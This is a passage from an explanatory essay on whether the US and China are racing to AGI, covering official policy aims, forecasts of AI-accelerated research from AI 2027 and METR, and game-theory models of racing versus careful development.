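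Much of the evidence that China is not racing to AGI comes from official documents. The AI+ Initiative, the country's broadest AI plan, focuses on getting AI into industry, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more naturally as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Some Chinese researchers do want AGI but doubt that ever larger language models will lead to it. They put their hopes in robots and other machines that learn from the physical world.

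Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, interprets China's aims very differently. He finds AGI in local government initiatives from 2020 onwards and argues that the AI+ plan turned AGI-linked targets into benchmarks for national modernisation. In his account, Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs so that it can control general intelligence itself, and wide adoption for commercial value and political legitimacy. He sees these two aims as supporting each other. He and *Transformer* could both be right about the AI+ plan if it sets goals that would require something like AGI without using the word, in which case the wording of plans is weak evidence of whether China is racing.

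Chinese companies are more open about their aims. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In June 2026 Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model within the year, Shen (2026) reports in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*. But Chinese companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says four American companies have announced a total of $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. It describes the Chinese companies as playing a different game, though it acknowledges that they too are rushing to build world-class models.

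China's low spending is weaker evidence that it isn't racing than it seems, because China can't buy the chips a bigger effort would need. A government might promote efficient models and practical uses because it doesn't care about AGI, or because it wants AGI badly but is short of chips. Better evidence would be how Beijing used a large new supply of chips, or whether it took chips from profitable companies to give to one project. *AI 2027* predicts that kind of transfer, but *Transformer* found no public sign of it.

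China could also be unwilling to fall behind even if AGI is not its goal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A race scenario can work with this weaker motive, but the Chinese government should then mostly react to American moves, because it would have little reason to gamble on a breakthrough of its own.

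The American government's aims aren't entirely clear either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. President Trump dismissed a proposed slowdown in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (recounted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), but he didn't say what winning would consist of.

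### How the race story took hold in Washington

Transformer traces the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021, a national commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

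After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a belief spread among officials in the Biden administration that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China has a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", and that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. *AI 2027* titles its mid-2026 chapter "China Wakes Up". After publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his thesis, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

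People have since used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to deny China advanced chips, while under Trump, David Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to build its own. Opponents of a Californian safety bill warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told *Transformer* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

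This history shows who gained from the story, but not whether the story is true. A defence contractor can have a financial interest in a real threat. *Transformer* discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and another research centre that helped to shape Biden's chip policy.

The belief that China is about to win has also persisted despite a lot of evidence against it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) examines the hidden advantages that people credit to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace missing chips. Some famous researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to let the US slow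 down, nobody had a clear answer. In the worked example, officials agreed to a pause as soon as the numbers showed they would stay ahead, but real officials might keep asking for a bigger lead.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, American chip policy decides who leads. In the first scenario, Washington has cracked down on smuggling, blocked the renting of chips abroad, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and obstructed distillation. American models are 12–24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the American breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The US and its allies write the rules for AI, and their lead gives them leverage over Beijing in safety talks.

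In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open, Washington loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts its models to use faster, its military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap, adequate AI across the poorer parts of the world. Anthropic argues that a race this close would also make companies on both sides release models with less testing.

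The case that chips are decisive is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor the US could control.

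ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that armies and economies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. If AI needs ten years or more to change national power, a lead in 2028 matters much less, and controls that push China into building its own advanced chips could harm America more than they help it. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still lags far behind. On timing, it offers little beyond its expectation that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies.

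Both camps can cite events since May. Bloomberg Intelligence took DeepSeek's gains in October as a reason to doubt that the controls work. The gap then widened in November, shortly after the tighter rules on renting and better defences against distillation came in. Anthropic would have predicted this, but new American models and the revised index also contributed to the wider gap.

Anthropic is also a competitor in the race it describes. By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had judged that it was winning. The measures it recommends would deprive its Chinese rivals of chips, stop them from learning from its models and promote American AI abroad. Its concern about authoritarian governments may be sincere, but its two scenarios are likely to make those measures look good.

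In both 2028 scenarios, Washington makes nearly all the important choices. When the US tightens export controls in the first, Beijing gives its chipmakers more money and Chinese companies keep looking for loopholes, but China does little else. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI companies slow down while preserving the American lead. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global AI governance. If the Chinese government believed this, it might restrict its own exports or put pressure on Taiwan, but neither scenario includes such a move.

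## Self-improvement and the growth of a lead

Released Chinese models were about six to nine months behind American ones at the end of 2026. If AI kept improving at a steady pace, China would get each new capability less than a year late, and the gap might not matter much. But most race scenarios assume that the leader's AI will help build a better AI, which will then do research even faster. AI researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, and it could turn a small lead into a large one.

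### The multiplier in *AI 2027*

The progress multiplier covers the whole process of algorithmic research, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person may raise it only a little. In the table below, the values up to September 2027 come from *AI 2027*, and the last two come from its technical supplement, the *Takeoff Forecast*.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Stage of AI research |
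|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 assists human researchers |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research |
| August 2027 | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 runs as 300,000 fast copies |
| November 2027 | 250 | Superintelligent AI researcher |
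| December 2027 | 2,000 | Superintelligence |

Four of these stages are formal milestones. A *superhuman coder* can do the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all the mental work of AI research, including choosing what to study. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at this work than the best human. The last milestone is superintelligence.

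The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of AI labour. In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, yet research goes only four times as fast. Coding is just one part of research, and extra code is of little use when there are too few chips to run experiments. Research also still depends heavily on human judgement, and even in June it would slow by half if OpenBrain's human researchers left.

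The forecasters dated the later milestones by guessing how long people working without AI would need to get from one to the next, then shortening that time to allow for AI help. For the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, they guessed 19 years. If AI sped up research by a constant factor of 25, that work would take nine months. If the factor instead rose smoothly from 25 to 250 during the step, the work would take about three and a half months, close to the three months in the story.

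The weak point of the calculation is the 19-year estimate, for which the forecasters' 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years. The same calculation converts the ends of that range to about two weeks and six years. For the final step to superintelligence, the range of human-only research time is 2.4 years to a million years.

### Why ten times the research isn't ten times the progress

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* estimates accounts for half of recent progress. The other half comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate because AI researchers do not speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations within a few months.

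Suppose AI normally advances by ten steps a year, five from algorithms and five from compute. A multiplier of 10 raises the contribution from algorithms to 50 steps but leaves compute at five. The total of 55 steps is 5.5 times the normal pace, which *AI 2027* rounds to five. With this even split, a multiplier of *m* speeds up total progress by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2. The "50x" in September 2027 therefore means that AI as a whole is improving about 25 times as fast as normal, not 50.

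### When the loop accelerates

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Each advance might make the next one so much harder that even a larger force of AI researchers takes longer to make it.

The key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Suppose AIs do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time. The next doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, because it needs less than twice as much research, and more time if *r* is below 1.

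Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the next four take:

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 29 months |
| 1 | 4.0 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 3.3 months | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 14 months |

Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinitely many doublings within about 22 months. That can't happen, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. The formula doesn't predict whether that happens after three more doublings or thirty.

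Researchers have tried to estimate *r* from the history of ordinary software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition software was about 1.4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The evidence leans slightly towards acceleration, but the range includes values at which the loop would quickly slow. People also did all the research behind the historical data, and an AI workforce might not get the same returns.

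### The compute objection

These calculations assume that extra researchers can keep working productively on the same chips. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Ege Erdil, first author on *Estimating Idea Production*, is sceptical of a software-driven explosion partly for this reason. In the past, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so the record doesn't show what more researchers would achieve without more chips.

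The need for compute could change the result completely. Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, so doubling only the researchers raises output by 41%. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would then have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If researchers and compute can't substitute for each other at all, a million extra AI researchers would add no output without more chips.

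*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests its title question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, companies could substitute researchers for compute fairly easily. When Whitfill and Wu assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers and compute became complements, so a shortage of one limited the value of the other. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and data from four companies isn't enough to determine that.

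Those who expect an explosion reply that AIs could get more out of each chip. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, estimates how much more. If AIs chose experiments ten times better, learned five times as much from each one, avoided bugs that would have wasted half of them, and ran each on a twenty-fifth of the compute, research would go 2,500 times as fast. That would be enough for even the highest multiplier in *AI 2027*. But the critique adds that any one of these gains would be remarkable, and that a speedup this large requires all four. A multiplier of 10 would require far less, such as learning twice as much from each experiment and running it on a fifth of the compute.

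*AI 2027* allows for scarce compute. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, so they do the thinking of some 15 million people, but they raise the AI research multiplier only to 50. A critic can still argue that this allowance is too small.

A better training method improves AI only after someone trains a model with it. If a big training run takes two months, researchers may discover a year's worth of new methods in that time while still using the old model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to their forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

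### From faster coding to faster progress

By 2026 AI was clearly helping AI companies with research, but it was much harder to tell how much, because the available figures measured different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

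METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked out in a July note what an eightfold rise in code means for a researcher's overall output. In its model, a researcher splits the day between coding and everything else, and does more coding once AI makes it cheap. The two equations are

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1).

Here *U* is how much more productive the researcher becomes, *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding, and *M* is the growth in code, which is 8. The share of time spent coding before AI is *β*, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If coding took half the researcher's time before AI, eight times as much code makes the researcher 2.7 to 2.9 times as productive for any *σ* from 0.5 to 2. The result therefore hardly depends on *σ*, the hardest of these quantities to measure, within that range.

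Progress depends on compute as well as researchers' productivity, so tripling productivity less than triples the pace of progress. METR estimates that researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times.

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2x from the company's best model at the time, and a later survey on its successor, Mythos Preview, found an average gain of 4x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the gains are this large because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain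 at around 1.6x. A later METR study of programmers measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A better approach is to look at how fast the models themselves improve instead of at productivity. The nonprofit METR did this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks from August to October, a small team reviewed scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

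METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

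The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Including unreleased models also makes a large difference. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic finished Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading hard to maintain.

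METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as for others. If a new kind of training raised Anthropic's pace, some of the acceleration would have happened without AI help, and that part might end once the company has used up the easy gains.

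The interviews suggest that AI helped, but the gains staff reported are hard to reconcile with the scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. If those answers were right, both conversion rates above imply that progress should be well over twice as fast. The staff may be exaggerating, or the biggest gains may be too recent to show up in the scores, since the newest model in the study finished training only in September or October.

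METR saw no sign that a shortage of good ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop the acceleration within a year. This counts against the compute objection, at least for the near future. But the team had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and was not confident in its final view. Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI was not running the research by itself.

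Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full statement.

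Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. But METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. They also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

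A doubling at one company is therefore plausible, though the exact figure is uncertain. The figure applies to well-specified tasks, where developers can easily train and grade an AI. AI may be improving more slowly at work without clear right answers, such as deciding which research programme to fund, and a superhuman AI researcher would need to be good at that too.

### The 1.7x inference

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7x speedup. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x gives 0.72, or about the same speedup of 1.72x.

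This surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had pushed back the group's forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. The group now moved its forecast earlier, and everyone who wrote the update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

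Lifland and colleagues stress that 1.7x faster progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, for the reasons in METR's July note. Their conclusion that AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027* depends on how one converts between the speed of total progress and the speed of algorithmic research. By the half-and-half rule, 1.7x faster total progress corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic research alone. *AI 2027* has multipliers of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4 in the autumn of 2026 would be roughly on schedule. Either way, the scenario's multipliers for 2026 look much less far-fetched than they did a year earlier.

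To forecast the later multipliers, the team kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November, and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When it also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later. The team could not confidently explain why its model had been wrong before. The forecast rests on one new measurement, and most of the evidence for that measurement is secret, so the forecast could change again just as quickly when the next measurement arrives.

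### What happens to a lead

People usually state a lead in calendar months, which hides most of the effect of AI self-improvement. If neither side has help from AI, a follower two months behind has two months of human-pace research to catch up on. If AI has been making the leader's research 25 times faster, the same two-month lead amounts to fifty months of research at human pace.

The difference in speed then adds to the gap. In August 2027, OpenBrain has a research speed multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has one of 10, so the gap grows by 15 months of research every calendar month. A gap of 50 months in August would grow to 95 months by November, even if neither side got any faster.

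The starting figure of 50 months is somewhat too high for the story, because OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June. If the multiplier rose smoothly to 25 by August, the gap that month would be about 33 months, roughly the time between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. This figure counts only better algorithms, not extra compute. A gap of this size is why officials in the story can treat two months as a matter of national survival.

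A lead in research time can overstate a lead in power, because later research may produce much less than earlier research. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year with human researchers. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off.

Suppose the current approach to AI has ten years of human-pace research left in it. A leader working at 25 times that pace would use it up in just under five months. A follower working at 10 times human pace, and starting fifty months of human-pace research behind, would need 17 months. The gap would widen to about ten years of research, then close completely if the leader didn't find a new approach in the meantime. Diminishing returns would eventually let the follower catch up, but the leader would have about a year to use its advantage.

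Copying can help the follower sooner. With multipliers of 25 and 10, DeepCent could stop the gap from growing if it obtained 60% of OpenBrain's new discoveries and had not already made any of those itself. This is why the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain matters so much, and why the White House wiretaps employees to find him. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar reason. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights.

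Stolen secrets also go out of date faster when the leader is moving fast. At a multiplier of 25, the leader makes 25 months of progress at the human pace in the month it takes a stolen method to reach Beijing. DeepCent also needs chips to use what it steals. Six months after stealing Agent-2, it is running an improved version of the model but progressing at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

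The speed-ups of 2026 are much smaller, and their effect on the American lead would be hard to see. Suppose an American company doubled its overall pace a year ago, while a Chinese rival seven months behind continued at the old pace. The rival would now need 19 months at that pace to reach the American company's current level. But its calendar lag, the time since the American company was at the rival's current level, would have grown only from seven months to nine and a half. Published estimates of the lag already differ by more than that two-and-a-half-month increase, and a government that watched only the calendar lag could miss most of the change. A real follower would probably do better than this one, since it could speed up its research with its own models and others on the market.

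## Why each side speeds up: the race as a game

If a two-month lead can grow into years of research, as in *AI 2027*, a government has good reason to fear falling behind. But two governments that both fear this could agree to go slowly together, so fear alone doesn't explain a race. Game theory shows how both can prefer going slowly together and still speed up.

### One table, then the same table with one number changed

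Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for the United States and the second is how good it is for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these numbers in *Against racing to AGI* to set out the view they oppose.

| | China is careful | China races |
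|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same goes for China, so both race and get 2. That outcome is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing course alone. Both would get 3 if both were careful, but even if the two governments agreed on this, each would still have an incentive to race. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

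Now suppose the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would end up with an AI it can't control and a frightened nuclear-armed rival.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States still does better to race if China races, but it now does better to be careful if China is careful. The game has two equilibria, one where both countries race and one where both are careful, and both countries prefer the careful one. This is called a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each go after a hare instead if they doubt the other will wait for the stag.

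The amount of trust a stag hunt requires depends on its payoffs. If the United States thinks China will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever China does. So the United States should be careful only if *p* is above two thirds. If racing were worth 1 instead of 2 when China also races, *p* would only need to be above one half.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt of this second, more forgiving sort. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. On these values, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine, so they think an agreement could work with far from perfect checks. But the threshold is low because they value mutual restraint ten times as highly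 as a mutual race, and people who favour racing would dispute that.

### RAND's model of a single decision

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build the payoffs from quantities that people can debate separately. Two countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The model assumes that AGI will arrive and that exactly one country will build it first. That country gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from using AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

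If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the expected gain is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

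| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for it, 42 for the other | 63 for it, 27 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 45 each |

With a cost of 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 60 instead of 70. With a cost of 25, each can safely stay slow if it is more than 72% sure the other will too. That threshold is the gain from accelerating divided by the cost, or 18/25. With a cost of 19, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each country would have to be about 95% sure of the other. The shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt therefore changes little until the cost is well above the gain.

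Even when the penalty for danger is 25, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to, because the full penalty applies as soon as one country speeds up and the second adds nothing to it. This assumption is doubtful, since a leader with a close rival may cut more corners, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those to relax. If the second country added more than 18 to the penalty, it would do better to stay slow even if its rival were racing.

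The model also assumes that both governments see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose Washington puts the shared danger at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing would then accelerate whatever Washington did, and if Washington knew this, it would accelerate too. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore isn't enough to prevent a race.

The danger also depends on how people build AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safeguards and careful training change the odds of disaster, so developing AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. In the RAND model, however, better safeguards can also encourage racing. If they cut the cost of acceleration from 25 to 10, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and two countries that had been trusting each other and getting payoffs of 70 would start to race and get 60.

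### Deciding again and again

Governments can revisit their choice every year, and repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma because each side can punish cheating later. This fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI ends the game and has the same chance of arriving in every round. Until it arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose first that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. With a shared cost of 10, a country facing a slow rival gets 8 more when AGI arrives if it has accelerated than if it has stayed slow, so staying slow has to earn enough more beforehand to make up the difference. If the chance of AGI is 10% a round, staying slow must earn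 about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50%, it must earn 8 more per round.

Countries can also react to each other. Under a strategy called *grim trigger*, both start at the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate for good. A cheat then has an edge for only one round, but exposes itself to the shared cost whenever AGI arrives. If both paths earn the same returns in the meantime, the model's condition for restraint simplifies to

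*c* > *q*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a cost of 10 and a gain of 18, restraint holds as long as *q* is below about 56%. The same two countries would certainly race if they chose only once.

A round here is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. An agreement could therefore work while AGI is far off but fail as AGI gets close, or when AI does so much of the research that a year's progress fits into a month. Slow detection has the same effect. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing chance of AGI to future work, but it would probably make an agreement harder to keep. If both governments can see that the agreement will break down in, say, 2029, the threat of punishment in 2029 no longer deters cheating before then, because both will be racing that year anyway. The agreement could then unravel years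 early, as cooperation does in a repeated game when both players know which round is the last.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND researcher, reaches a gloomier result. In its first model, the United States and China get the most economic growth if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

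Repetition supports restraint in one RAND study and undermines it in the other. The studies may not contradict each other, since the threat of future punishment deters only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. A country that expects its rival to get a wonder weapon next year gains little by threatening to retaliate the year after. Root finds cooperation again only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others. The two could then have reason to work together to keep AGI from spreading. Both studies therefore make restraint depend on a shared danger.

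### Trading safety for speed

In these models, a country is either careful or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead allows any number of teams and lets each choose how careful to be. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

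A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its hostility, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team keeps cutting its safety level until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

The risk of disaster in equilibrium also depends on what the teams know. The table below applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with a maximum skill of 2. At that setting, the most skilled team possible has twice as large an advantage over the least skilled as a team would gain by dropping every precaution.

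| Hostility | Teams | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk, so an agreement between the two governments would do little to reduce it if five American companies were still racing one another.

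When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader cuts its safety level just far enough that the second-placed team gives up trying to overtake it. At a hostility of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, and a team that knows nobody's skill can't tell whether it is in a close race.

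These patterns have exceptions. If skill matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. With a maximum skill of 4 and a hostility of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. When skill matters little and hostility is low, teams are safer if they know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own.

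The two models concern different kinds of knowledge, so knowledge can be dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* even though Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to share more of it. In the RAND model, a country needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the slow pace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams have no agreement to keep, and they learn how close the others are. If inspectors reported that China had stopped training a model, they could calm Washington, but they could alarm it if they added that the model was two weeks from completion. In practice, it would be hard for them to learn that training had stopped without also learning how far it had got.

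The model is mainly useful for showing which way each factor pushes, and why. The percentages above aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured hostility on this scale or how much speed a company gains by dropping a safety test.

### The case for racing

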